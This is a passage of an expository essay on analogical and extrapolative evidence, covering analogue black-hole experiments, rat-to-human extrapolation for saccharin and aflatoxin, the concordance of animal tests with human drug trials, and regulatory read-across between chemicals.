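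Thébault claims less for some other analogue experiments. An oil droplet bouncing on a vibrating fluid can "walk" across the surface, pushed by the waves it creates, and some of its motions resemble those of quantum particles. This behaviour is similar to an old theory of Louis de Broglie's, in which a wave guides each particle. Evans and Thébault (2020), in *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?*, conclude that the droplets illustrate how such a mechanism might work but do not confirm that it guides electrons. The droplet's visible wave corresponds to something in de Broglie's theory that nobody can observe, whereas the sound in a condensate corresponds to radiation that an observer could in principle detect.

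### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich 2019) argues that the experiments confirm nothing about black holes. On its account, experiments on condensates can support the claim that anything quantum field theory in curved spacetime accurately describes will radiate if it has a horizon. But concluding that real black holes radiate requires assuming that the theory describes them accurately. The argument is therefore circular, because physicists hoped to test that assumption by looking for the radiation.

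They make the same objection to the probabilistic version, arguing that anyone who lets X raise the probability that black holes radiate has already assumed that black holes may be the kind of thing to which X applies. They find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole". They compare this to a case about consciousness. Some philosophers think that any system organised in the right way is conscious, perhaps even the population of China taken as a whole. Suppose a sceptic gives this view a probability of 0.01. On the Bayesian account, each conscious human she meets should raise that probability a little, although meeting humans does nothing to address her doubt.

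The example can include this objection. Let F be the claim that quantum field theory in curved spacetime describes real black holes at all. Suppose that black holes do not radiate if F is false, and that the earlier figures hold only if F is true. A sceptic who gives F a probability of 0.1 then gives the black-hole effect a probability of 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07 before the experiment and 0.1 × 0.76, or about 0.076, after it. No matter how many media show the effect, her probability cannot exceed 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because nothing that happens in a condensate bears on F.

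Crowther and colleagues are therefore right that the experiments leave the largest doubt untouched. But they go too far in saying that there is no confirmation, since the sceptic's probability does rise. They allow that a Bayesian may become somewhat more confident, and object mainly to the claim that the support could become conclusive. If "confirm" means only "raise the probability", the dispute is largely about how much the experiments raise it, which depends on how probable F was beforehand.

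### Ordinary support from analogy

Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, take a position between the two. They think the experiments give modest support to Hawking's prediction, as tests on mice do to predictions about people. In their view, this kind of circularity need not ruin an inductive argument. Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon also assumed that light behaves there as it does on earth, yet few would deny that his observations gave some support to his conclusion.

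They argue that the laboratory analogy meets Hesse's three conditions. First, people could recognise likenesses, such as the resemblance between a black hole and a waterfall, before Unruh matched the equations. Second, the connection in the source might also hold in the target, because both derivations use equations that are known or expected to fail at short distances, and in the fluid this failure doesn't undermine the result. Third, there is no known critical difference. Here they rely partly on Unruh, who allowed that something could make gravity behave differently but found it "hard to imagine what that something could be". They also use his proof that the quantum noise added by an amplifier, a device that strengthens a weak signal, depends only on the amplifier's classical behaviour. A horizon acts as an amplifier, so if this is right, even the experiments with water waves have some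 bearing on quantum radiation.

Nappo and Cangiotti also reject the advice of Dardashti and colleagues to use unfamiliar media, because experimenters need to understand a medium well to recognise the effect when it occurs. They prefer experiments closer to the conditions of a black hole, just as a drug test on mice is a better guide to people than one on lizards. They therefore favour spontaneous radiation over waves that someone has sent in. The two recommendations about media are partly compatible. An experimenter must know enough about the medium to identify the radiation, but if she already knows it will appear, she learns little from seeing it.

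The comparison with Galileo is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it makes the black-hole argument look stronger than it is. Galileo assumed that light travels in straight lines in one more place, when it did so everywhere anyone had looked. The black-hole argument assumes that unknown physics at short distances doesn't change the result, in a regime that nobody has examined. Unruh's difficulty in imagining an obstacle is weak evidence that there is none. Nobody in 1871 had imagined the theory that replaced Stoney's vibrating atoms, and physicists expect to need a new theory at the Planck length too. The support is real on Nappo and Cangiotti's account, but it remains small until someone has a better reason to think that gravity and fluids are alike in this respect.

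### Models of the early universe

Laboratory models of the expanding universe may be easier to check than models of black holes, because the early universe left traces that astronomers can observe. The theory Hawking used also predicts that the expansion of space creates particles, and physicists have produced a laboratory version of this process. Parra López (2024), in *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory*, studied both the cosmic process and condensates that imitate it. Switching the imitation on and off might itself create particles. He found that once the switching is fast enough not to disturb the process in between, making it faster still hardly changes the number produced.

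The advantage comes from the target, which astronomers can observe. Many cosmologists think the universe went through *inflation*, a brief period of extremely rapid expansion that stretched tiny quantum fluctuations into the slight differences in density from which galaxies later grew. The theory predicts a particular pattern in these differences, and astronomers have measured a pattern that fits. In the example, such a measurement can raise the probability of F, which no experiment on a condensate can do. An experimenter who models the early universe can also find that her model doesn't match observations of the sky.

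Crowther and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this evidence. Cosmologists still dispute whether inflation happened, and critics complain that it has so many versions that one is bound to fit the observations. A rival model, *string gas cosmology*, makes the same predictions for everything astronomers can currently measure, but it derives them from the heat of a gas of strings, without using quantum field theory in curved spacetime. The measured pattern therefore supports that theory only if inflation, or another model that uses it, is correct.

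## Rats as evidence about people: saccharin, aflatoxin and the record of animal tests

Toxicologists may not feed people a suspected poison for years to see whether they develop cancer, so they feed it to rats and draw a conclusion about people. Philosophers call this kind of inference *extrapolation*, which means applying a causal finding from one population to another. Toxicologists know far more about people than physicists know about black holes, because they can examine people's urine, liver cells and medical records.

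### Saccharin

Saccharin is a sweetener about 300 times as sweet as sugar, and the body passes it into the urine unchanged. It came under suspicion after researchers reported in 1969 that rats fed large amounts of a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin had developed bladder tumours. American officials acted against cyclamate first, but either sweetener could have caused the tumours.

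Chowaniec and Hicks (1979), in *Response of the rat to saccharin*, report one of the experiments that followed. Every day for two years, they gave 125 rats 2 grams of sodium saccharin per kilogram of body weight in their water, gave 150 rats 4 grams per kilogram in their food, and gave 105 rats none. Three rats developed bladder tumours, all males on the higher dose. People generally take in less than one milligram per kilogram a day, according to *Saccharin and Its Salts* (1999), an evaluation by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, so the rats on the higher dose ate more than 4,000 times as much for their weight. To match them, a person weighing 70 kilograms would have to eat 280 grams of saccharin a day, which is as sweet as 84 kilograms of sugar.

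Toxicologists use such high doses to make weak effects detectable in small groups of animals. A sweetener that gave cancer to one user in 10,000 would harm thousands of people in a large country, but an experiment on 100 rats with the same risk would show no extra tumours 99 times out of 100. But high doses may also produce effects that never occur at low doses.

In the 1970s the inference from rats to people would have passed Bartha's test. Saccharin reaches the bladder in both species, and nobody knew of a critical difference between them. Governments acted on the inference. According to *Saccharin and cancer*, the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to ban saccharin in 1977, but Congress passed a law that required a warning label instead. Shoppers read that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals" and had to judge for themselves what that meant for people.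 In the same year, an expert committee of two United Nations agencies cut the acceptable daily intake from 5 to 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, according to IARC's *Saccharin and Its Salts*. Its table of national rules shows that Canada allowed saccharin at the table and in medicines but not in manufactured food or drinks. IARC's *Saccharin* (1987) put the sweetener in Group 2B, for substances that are possibly carcinogenic to people.

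By 1999 researchers had worked out how the tumours arise. At very high doses of sodium saccharin, a solid containing calcium phosphate forms in the rat's urine. It kills cells in the bladder lining, other cells multiply to replace them, and the rapid division can lead to tumours. The solid forms only if the urine has a pH of at least 6.5, is highly concentrated, and contains a lot of calcium phosphate and protein. As far as IARC could tell, only rats have this combination.

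The best evidence for this account comes from comparing saccharin's acid, sodium salt and calcium salt. Rats have about the same concentration of saccharin in their urine whichever form they eat, so if saccharin itself caused the tumours, all three forms should do so. But the acid and the calcium salt produced no tumours when rats ate them alone, and high doses of several other sodium salts produced the same solid in the urine. Doses of sodium saccharin that make a rat's bladder cells multiply have no such effect in mice, hamsters or guinea pigs.

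Chowaniec and Hicks had seen part of this mechanism without recognising it. The urine of males that drank saccharin became alkaline, and three of them died when crystals blocked the urethra. Mineral deposits accompanied all three bladder tumours. But they found no consistent link between crystals and thickening of the bladder lining, so they suggested that saccharin might speed the growth of existing tumour cells. Three tumours are too few to rule out chance. IARC found an effect only in rats whose exposure included the time around birth or began by the age of 30 days.

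In 1999 IARC concluded that the mechanism was "not relevant to humans" and moved saccharin to Group 3, which covers substances that it cannot classify and does not imply that they are safe. The mechanism accounted for the change, since IARC still rated the evidence from animals as sufficient and the evidence from people as inadequate. An early Canadian study had found about 1.6 times the usual risk of bladder cancer among men who used artificial sweeteners, but not among women, and later population studies did not confirm it. The finding about the mechanism leaves open whether saccharin could harm people in some other way, but IARC also had some evidence on that question, since saccharin does not bind to DNA in the rat's bladder. The American warning labels disappeared in 2000.

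European regulators took longer to discount the rat tumours. In 1995 their committee thought that saccharin probably did not cause bladder cancer in people, but nobody had proved it, so the committee took the tumours into account "as a matter of prudence". The highest dose that had caused no tumours in rats was 500 milligrams of sodium saccharin per kilogram. The committee divided this by the customary safety factor of 100 to get a limit of 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 3.8 milligrams of saccharin without the sodium. The factor allows for people being more sensitive than rats and for some people being more sensitive than others.

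Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2024), in *Re‐evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)*, carried out the next review for the European Food Safety Authority. They judged the tumours irrelevant to people and looked for another harm. In an eight-week study, rats on 3,420 milligrams of saccharin per kilogram weighed 15% less than they should have. The panel doubled the usual factor because the study had found no harmless dose, and doubled it again because the study was short:

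3,420 / (100 × 2 × 2) = 8.55, which they rounded to 9 milligrams per kilogram

The limit more than doubled, from 3.8 to 9, but it is still based on rat data. The panel declined to extrapolate to people one effect whose mechanism it understood, but still extrapolated another because it knew of no critical difference between rats and people.

### Aflatoxin

Aflatoxins are poisons produced by moulds that grow on maize and peanuts. Scientists discovered them after an outbreak of liver disease among turkeys in 1960. The most dangerous, aflatoxin B1, causes liver cancer in people. Animals vary enormously in their response to it. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) cites an experiment in which 70% of trout developed liver tumours a year after eating food with 8 parts per billion of the toxin. Rats are also susceptible, but Swiss mice,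 a common laboratory strain, had no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion.

Aflatoxin B1 does no damage until liver enzymes turn it into an unstable compound called an epoxide, which attaches to DNA and causes mutations. Other enzymes can neutralise the epoxide first. Eaton and a colleague compared how fast liver extracts from several species made the epoxide under identical conditions. Mouse liver made it about five times as fast as human liver, and rat liver about three times as fast. Based on this step alone, mice would seem to be in the most danger.

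The next step explains why they are not. *65 Years On from Aflatoxin Discovery* (Eaton and Kensler, 2026) reports that mouse livers constantly make an enzyme that neutralises the epoxide extremely well. Rats have a similar enzyme, but their livers do not make it all the time. The human versions have no measurable effect on the epoxide.

| | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at which the liver makes the epoxide, compared with human liver | About 5 times | About 3 times | 1 |
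| Enzyme that neutralises the epoxide | Always present and very effective | Effective but not always present | No measurable effect |
| Liver cancer from aflatoxin in adults | Highly resistant | Yes | Yes |

The rat is therefore a better guide than the mouse, although rats and mice are much more closely related to each other than to us. It is not an exact guide. At the low concentrations found in human diets, the enzyme CYP1A2 makes most of the epoxide in human liver, but the rat's version seems to make little epoxide. Researchers also have to compare species at a realistic dose. One group tested human enzymes only at 25 micromolar or more and concluded that CYP3A4 mattered most. Eaton and colleagues reply that CYP3A4 becomes the main enzyme only above about 10 micromolar, and that CYP1A2 makes more than 95% of the epoxide at 0.1 micromolar.

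### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel used aflatoxin as his main example in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sets out the two problems Steel tried to solve. The first, which Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*, is that to trust an experiment on rats, we need to know that rats and people respond to the toxin in the same way. But if we already knew how people respond, we would not need the rats. The second is that a model always differs from its target in some ways that affect the outcome, so an account that required identical mechanisms would never allow extrapolation.

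Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*, which *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolation from animals, also proposes. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, where they can experiment freely, and then compare it with the mechanism in people only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ.

This breaks the circle because a single step is often much easier to study in people than the final outcome. Toxicologists could measure the pH and protein of human urine without giving anyone saccharin, and they could add aflatoxin to human liver extracts in a dish. They can also test the urine of people who have eaten contaminated food for a product of the damage that the epoxide does to DNA. If they find it, every step up to the DNA damage must have occurred in those people. Researchers still need some idea of where the species are likely to differ, which they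 can get partly from differences among animals, like the one between rats and mice.

Steel also states conditions under which the inference is valid, which he calls the extrapolation theorem. The toxin must cause cancer in rats, and it must not also protect against cancer by another route. It then follows that the toxin raises the risk in the human population if the same mechanism works without interruption in at least some people. A simple version shows why. Let p be the share of people in whom every step works, and e the average increase in risk among them. Everyone else has no increase, so the average effect is

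p × e + (1 − p) × 0 = pe

which is above zero whenever p and e are. For aflatoxin, p is above zero because some people's livers make the epoxide and fail to neutralise it. For the crystals that form in rat urine, p is zero as far as anyone knows.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If the mechanism works in one person in a hundred and raises that person's risk by ten percentage points, the average risk across the population rises by only a tenth of a point. The size may also depend on something the animals lack. Aflatoxin, for example, is much more dangerous to people infected with hepatitis B, a virus that laboratory rats do not carry.

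Russo supports the approach but finds gaps in it. Several mechanisms could produce the same statistics, so showing that aflatoxin causes cancer in people does not show that it does so by the same mechanism as in rats. She also notes that doctors who apply the results of a clinical trial to other patients usually compare no mechanisms at all. Francesco Guala, another philosopher, holds that the claim that a model can be extrapolated remains an empirical hypothesis in each case. Steel has conceded that comparative process tracing is a form of reasoning by analogy. It resembles Bartha's test with an added instruction to check the factors most likely to fail. Anyone who carries a social programme to a new place faces the same circle.

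A later writer on extrapolation accepted Steel's reasoning but doubted his facts. He found no support in the scientific literature for the claim that rats are a good model for aflatoxin and mice a poor one, and he pointed to studies in which infant mice developed cancer. *Further Studies on the Carcinogenic Action of Certain Lactones and Related Substances* gives some support to this doubt, reporting that aflatoxin caused tumours under the skin in mice as well as rats in experiments from the 1960s.

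The review by Eaton and colleagues largely supports a narrower version of Steel's claim. It attributes resistance to adult mice, and the enzyme that protects them works in the liver. This is consistent with tumours under the skin of mice, and with tumours in infant mice if they do not yet make enough of the enzyme. Aflatoxin can therefore cause cancer in mice, but the liver of an adult mouse is a poor guide to the human liver. *A Comparative Study on Aflatoxin B1 Metabolism in Mice and Rats* (Steyn, Pitout and Purchase, 1971) found that mice turn aflatoxin into three unidentified compounds that rats do not make, and considered whether this might explain the resistance. Later research attributed it instead to the speed with which mice neutralise the epoxide.

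### Whether evolution makes animals poor models

In the 1990s the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued that animals usually differ from people in ways that affect experimental results. They distinguished using animals to suggest hypotheses about people, as any fruitful analogy might, from using them to test those hypotheses. Testing requires that no difference between the animal and people affect the result, and they thought evolution makes this very unlikely.

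Their reason is that natural selection preserves what an organ does without preserving how it does it. Birds and mammals both fill their blood with oxygen, but birds use air sacs to pass air through their lungs in one direction, while mammals draw it in and out with a diaphragm. Cats, rats, pigs and people can all dispose of the poison phenol. People attach sulphate to about 80% of it and a sugar acid to about 12%. For rats the figures are 45% and 40%, while pigs have trouble with the sulphate method and cats with the sugar acid. LaFollette and Shanks add that the parts of an organism depend on one another, so even a part that two species share may behave differently in each. They conclude that we could be confident in an animal model only after testing people, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

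Some critics of animal testing are right that similar function and close kinship are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, but their standard for testing is too strict. Rats and people use different enzymes to convert aflatoxin into its epoxide, and do so at different speeds. Both differences affect how much cancer aflatoxin causes, yet the rat experiments correctly indicated that it causes liver cancer in people. The important question is whether a difference interrupts the mechanism, and researchers can investigate that without first knowing the answer. Researchers could not deliberately expose people to aflatoxin in a trial, so the case against it rests on animal experiments and studies of populations that ate contaminated food.

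LaFollette and Shanks also considered the reply that animal tests work. The philosopher Ronald Giere had written that about thirty agents were known to cause cancer in people, and that all of them caused cancer in rats at high doses. That record measures only the test's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful substances it catches. Its *specificity*, the share of harmless substances it clears, matters just as much. In one test, rats developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that were probably harmless to people, a specificity of 5%.

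With those figures, a positive result in rats would be almost useless, because it would occur for every carcinogen and for 95% of harmless substances. It would raise the odds that a substance causes cancer in people by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so a 10% chance would become about 10.5%. Twenty substances are too few to estimate the 95% rate precisely, and the high doses probably cause some of the false alarms, as with saccharin. But the example shows why a list of successes cannot establish that a test is reliable.

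### How many treatments carry over to people

Researchers have since collected much larger records. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) examined 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, half had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial (one that assigns patients to treatments by chance), and 5% approval. Yet the paper also reports an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people.

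These figures are compatible because the 86% compares how often animal and human studies of the same treatment came out positive. It is not the share of treatments that worked in animals and then also worked in people. If 80% of a drug's animal studies and 69% of its human studies were positive, the ratio would be 69/80, or about 0.86. Ineichen and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.86 for 62 treatments that each had at least five animal studies. A treatment can score well on this measure and never win approval, because many of the studies in people were small and had no control group. Only half of the randomised trials were positive, compared with 79% of animal studies.

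The 5% does not measure how often animals misled researchers either. Out of every 100 treatments, 60 never reached a randomised trial, some probably for lack of money, so nobody knows whether the animal results would have held in people. Five of the other 40, or one in eight, won approval. In about 31% of cases where the dates could be compared, the first animal experiment came after the first study in people, so it could not have predicted that study's result.

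Ineichen and colleagues think much of the agreement comes from faults that animal studies and early trials share. Many of these studies do not assign subjects to groups at random or hide from the researchers which group received the treatment. Both omissions tend to make treatments look better than they are, so the two kinds of study can agree even when both overstate the benefit. In a review of 37 stroke treatments, the benefit was smaller in early trials than in animals, and smaller still in large trials.

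Some failures also come from how experiments are designed rather than from differences between species. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while the patients were mostly old and had other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals got their drugs about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, and people got them after about 19.4 minutes. Such differences affect the outcome, as a missing enzyme does, but experimenters could remove them.

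The success rate depends heavily on the stage at which counting starts. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. About 20% of the studies led to trials in people. The reviewers could trace the outcome of 83 drugs, and only three (3.6%) won approval as the first drug of their kind for the injury that researchers had treated in animals. All 83 had already moved beyond animals, so the share among all the drugs studied must be lower. Another 29 won approval for some other condition, which is weak evidence about whether the animal model was a good one.

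### What an animal test says about side effects

Drug companies also use animals to test whether a drug is safe enough to give to people. An often-cited 2000 study by Harry Olson and colleagues looked at the harmful effects of 150 drugs in people and found that 71% of those effects had also appeared in animals. Dogs, monkeys and other non-rodents alone showed 63% of them, and rodents alone showed 43%. Agreement between animals and people was above 80% for effects on the blood, the gut and the heart, but below 35% for the skin.

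That study measures sensitivity, so it cannot tell a company how worried to be when a drug harms animals. A later study of 182 drugs by an industry consortium measured both kinds of error. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, give its sensitivity as 48% and its specificity as 84%. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 drugs harm people in some way:

| | Harms people | Does not harm people | Total |
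|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No harm in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Before the test, each drug has a 20% chance of harming people. That chance rises to 96/224, or about 43%, if the drug harms animals, and falls to 104/776, or about 13%, if it does not. The consortium's figures were 43% and 14%, and the difference is due to rounding.

Harm in animals is 0.48/0.16 = 3 times as common among drugs that harm people as among those that do not, so finding it multiplies the odds that a drug harms people by 3. This factor is called the *likelihood ratio*. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.52/0.84, or about 0.62. Harm in animals is therefore stronger evidence that a drug harms people than a clean result is that it does not.

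The consortium's result is often quoted the other way round, as showing that 86% of drugs that are safe in animals are also safe in people. But 80% of these drugs would be safe in people anyway, so a clean animal result raises the chance of safety by only about six percentage points. The same result would imply a very different risk in a more dangerous group of drugs. If half of all drugs harmed people, a positive animal finding would raise the chance of harm to 75%, and a clean one would lower it to 38%.

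Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, calculated likelihood ratios for 7,565 drugs and five species. Most findings of no toxicity in animals barely changed the odds of toxicity in people, with ratios close to 1. Findings of harm varied widely in value. For ordinary chemical drugs, a rash in animals multiplies the odds of a rash in people by 20, while a finding of general liver toxicity, in drugs of all kinds, multiplies them by only 2.2. If 5% of drugs cause each problem, the chance of a rash rises to 51%, but the chance of liver toxicity rises only to about 10%. Effects such as fatigue are also hard to predict, because animals cannot report how they feel. Monkeys gave the strongest signals overall.

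These ratios are less certain than they look. Liu and Fan, who work for the drug company Johnson & Johnson, had to estimate how many drugs lacked each effect in both animals and people, because studies do not look for every effect. They also left out drugs with no reported side effects in animals or none in people. The most serious gap, which affects every study of this kind, is that companies usually abandon drugs that badly harm animals, so nobody learns whether those drugs would have harmed people. If most of them were dangerous, the published figures understate how much animal tests protect people. If many were harmless, the tests have kept some useful medicines from patients.

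A likelihood ratio is an average over drugs, so it cannot replace examining the mechanism of the drug in question. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, worked in animals and in people, but the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect, which is caused by a virus that rodents do not carry.

### Whether animal tests cause drugs to fail

In 2026 Filipova and colleagues published a review of drug failures over six decades. Between 80% and 91% of the drugs that entered trials in people had failed, and the rate had not improved. On average, the studies they reviewed attributed about 77% of the failures to biological causes, meaning that the drug did not work, was unsafe, or did not reach the right part of the body in the right amount. Companies test for these problems in animals first, so the reviewers called for closer scrutiny of animal tests and more use of alternatives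 based on human cells and computer models. Several of the reviewers work for organisations that campaign against animal experiments.

Groenen objected in a letter to the journal that a drug's biological failure need not have a biological cause. Its makers may have chosen the wrong target in the body, the wrong patients or the wrong dose. He also suggested that the failure rate stays high for economic reasons, since companies drop weak drugs early and take on harder diseases as the easier ones are solved. In their reply, Filipova and colleagues agreed that such decisions matter. They said they had never called animal tests the main cause of failure and had not measured how well any animal test predicts results in people.

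That concession weakens the case against animal tests, because the 77% figure could have very different explanations. Suppose a company believes a protein causes a disease and develops a drug to block the protein. If the protein has nothing to do with the disease in people, the drug will fail for lack of effect. Animal tests may have wrongly made the protein look important, or the company may have believed it was important for other reasons. The records the reviewers used list "lack of effect" in both cases.

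Groenen's explanations have the same weakness. He cited the drug company AstraZeneca, which raised its success rate from 4% to 19% after changing how it developed drugs. Filipova and colleagues point out that the company changed its targets, patient selection and safety tests together, and also began to use more human tissue, so the improvement cannot show which change mattered. To settle the question, researchers would need to run animal tests and their proposed replacements on the same drugs and compare both sets of predictions with what happened in people.

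## One chemical as evidence about another

A toxicologist who extrapolates from rats to people compares the effects of one chemical in two species. When Schaumann tested meperidine in the 1930s, he compared two chemicals as well. He knew what morphine did to mice and people, and he had seen what meperidine did to mice. From this he inferred what meperidine would do to people.

Thébault holds that an argument of this kind makes its conclusion plausible but provides no confirming evidence. This seems too strict, because the S-shaped tails of the mice were much more informative than the drug's structure. Every compound in the series resembled morphine in structure, so structure alone gave no reason to single out meperidine.

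Some invented numbers show what the tail could add. Let 2% of such compounds relieve pain as morphine does, and let 90% of those curve the tail, compared with 1% of the rest. A compound that curves the tail then relieves pain with probability

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

The rise from 2% to 65% depends on the 1% figure, which Schaumann could only guess from the fact that nobody had seen the effect with any drug but morphine. Pharmacologists later found that both drugs act on the same receptors in the nervous system, which explains the curved tail as well as the pain relief.

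Schaumann used his analogy to choose a drug to test. Regulators sometimes accept an analogy between two chemicals in place of a test, a practice called *read-across*.

### The steps of read-across

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they make or import, with more data for larger quantities. It allows new animal tests only as a last resort. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks the files. Cartlidge, an ECHA official, said in a 2025 talk, *Grouping and read-across (human health)*, that about three-quarters of the files use read-across for at least one effect. A summary by the consultancy CIRS, *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives* (2026), puts read-across at 24.4% of the information supplied and experiments at 31.9%.

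Read-across usually predicts the result that an animal test on the target chemical would have given. Applying that result to people is a second inference, which has all the weaknesses of animal tests.

*Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The assessor first names the target chemical and the one effect in question, and decides how much uncertainty is tolerable. Setting this limit in advance prevents her from relaxing the standard once she has seen the answer. She then collects what is known about the target and searches for source chemicals.

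The search should apply a stated rule to a large database, and experts should not pick candidates by hand at this stage. This guards against the bias that affected Reid's list of planets, since a company that wants its chemical declared safe could easily find a harmless relative. The assessor uses expert judgement afterwards, when she discards candidates and gives her reasons.

The next step is to justify the remaining source chemicals. *Substantiating chemical groups for read-across using molecular response profiles* notes that structural similarity alone is not enough under ECHA's rules, so a company must also explain why the similarity allows a prediction. One possible explanation is that the body turns both chemicals into the same harmful product, or into products that act alike. Richarz assessed a case study of alcohols with three to six carbon atoms and a double bond. The enzyme that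 breaks down ordinary alcohol turns them into reactive compounds that damage the liver. The best-studied of them, 2-propen-1-ol, was also the worst case, so its harmless dose could serve as a cautious estimate for the others.

Another possible explanation is a shared *mode of action*, meaning that the chemicals cause harm in the same way. Warfarin, a blood thinner that is also a rat poison, blocks an enzyme that the body needs to reuse vitamin K. Several related chemicals contain a fragment that binds to the same enzyme, although the rest of their structures differ. Doctors knew from patients that warfarin can cause birth defects, which standard animal tests do not readily detect. European regulators therefore classified the related chemicals as harmful to unborn children too. The analogy was better evidence than testing each chemical on animals would have been.

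The assessor then compares the source and target chemicals for differences in structure, in how the body absorbs them and breaks them down, and in their effects. She puts the data in a table with a column for each chemical, so that missing entries are easy to see.

She can fill the gap with data from a single source chemical or a group. Suppose that three chemicals differ only in having a chain of 4, 6 or 10 carbon atoms, and that their highest harmless doses are 100, 200 and 400 milligrams per kilogram. For a target with 8 carbons, the trend gives 300, but a cautious assessor might use 100, the lowest figure in the group. Either estimate is more reliable than one for a chain of 14, which would extend the trend beyond the data.

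EFSA's earlier work on chlorate, a contaminant of food and drinking water, combined read-across with extrapolation between species. Chlorate and perchlorate both stop the thyroid gland from taking up iodine. EFSA had evidence from people for perchlorate but not for chlorate, and it had rat studies of both:

safe human dose of chlorate = safe human dose of perchlorate × (effective rat dose of chlorate / effective rat dose of perchlorate)

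In 2015 EFSA took perchlorate to be 10 times as potent as chlorate, so it multiplied the perchlorate limit of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day by 10 to get a chlorate limit of 3 micrograms. The calculation assumes only that the ratio between the chemicals' potencies is the same in rats and people. If rats were five times as sensitive as people to both chemicals, the factor of five would cancel.

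In the last step, the assessor rates the uncertainty of each earlier step as low, moderate or high, and compares the total with the level set at the start. If the total is too high, the assessor can add evidence, for instance from tests on cells, or ask for a test of the target chemical itself. EFSA prefers to use read-across alongside other evidence, and does not normally accept it in place of data that the law specifically requires.

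Bennekou and colleagues ask for a stronger justification when read-across suggests that a chemical is safe than when it suggests harm, since a mistaken warning errs on the side of caution. They also distinguish close similarity to several chemicals that have passed tests, which is good evidence that the target is harmless, from a lack of similarity to any known poison, which is not good evidence because the target may belong to a family that nobody has tested.

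### How often regulators accept the argument

ECHA's assessors judge these arguments using the agency's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)*, which sorts them by the number of source chemicals and the explanation offered. For an argument from a single source chemical, the assessor considers nine points, four that apply to every such argument and five that depend on the explanation. If a company argues that the source and target turn into the same compound, the assessor checks whether they do so quickly and completely, whether either causes harm before it changes, and whether other by-products cause harm.

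If the chemicals themselves are thought to have the same effect, the assessor examines their common mechanism instead. The Nordic Council of Ministers published an analysis of this kind for isobutylparaben, a preservative. Nobody had tested whether exposure to it around birth damages rats' sperm, so regulators relied on tests of butylparaben, a close relative. Young rats break butylparaben down slowly, so the intact chemical may cause the harm.

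The best figures on acceptance come from *testing proposals*, in which a company asks ECHA to approve a plan for new tests. Some companies propose to test one chemical and apply the result to another, which is called read-across. Cartlidge reports that ECHA accepted 49% of 304 read-across arguments from proposals made between 2008 and August 2023. An earlier count in *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* found that ECHA had approved 50 of 81 such proposals (62%) at least in part. ECHA accepted arguments more often when they drew on a group of chemicals rather than a single one, and when some data linked the source chemical to the target.

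Acceptance at this stage means only that the plan is reasonable. ECHA often reminded companies that they would have to justify the read-across again once they had the results. In one case it agreed that a company could test a related chemical for harm to mammals over 90 days, but not for harm to earthworms. In another it provisionally accepted a related chemical for effects on unborn young, but not for the 90-day test. Two chemicals can be similar enough to support one conclusion but not another, and the analogy between heat and a fluid is limited in the same way.

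When ECHA checks files for compliance, it often finds the completed read-across arguments inadequate. Cartlidge lists the usual faults: companies fail to identify the chemicals precisely, explain poorly why the prediction should hold, or supply poor studies or no data on how the body processes each chemical. In some cases the source and target clearly have different effects, but in many others the assessor cannot tell whether the effects differ because there are no data on the target to compare.

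Such an argument could still pass Bartha's test, which requires one known similarity among the critical factors and no known critical difference, so missing data don't count against a conjecture. ECHA does count missing data against a company. This stricter rule is reasonable because Bartha's test was meant to identify ideas worth investigating, while ECHA has to decide whether it can do without the investigation. If ECHA excused missing data, a company would also be better off knowing less about its chemical.

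Companies had some excuse for falling short. *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method (NAM)* points out that ECHA published its framework in 2015, when companies had already submitted most of the files or were well advanced with them, and that the framework contains no examples of accepted or rejected arguments. In one successful case, according to *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*, ECHA did not ask for an animal test of genetic damage for an industrial amine after its makers supplied results from a test on cells and data on a similar amine.

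The acceptance rate does not measure how often read-across gives the right answer, because ECHA may refuse a badly documented argument that reaches a true conclusion or accept a well-documented one that reaches a false conclusion. Refusals could provide a better measure. ECHA often responds to a weak argument by asking for a test of the target chemical, and researchers could compare the result with the company's prediction.

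### A number for similarity

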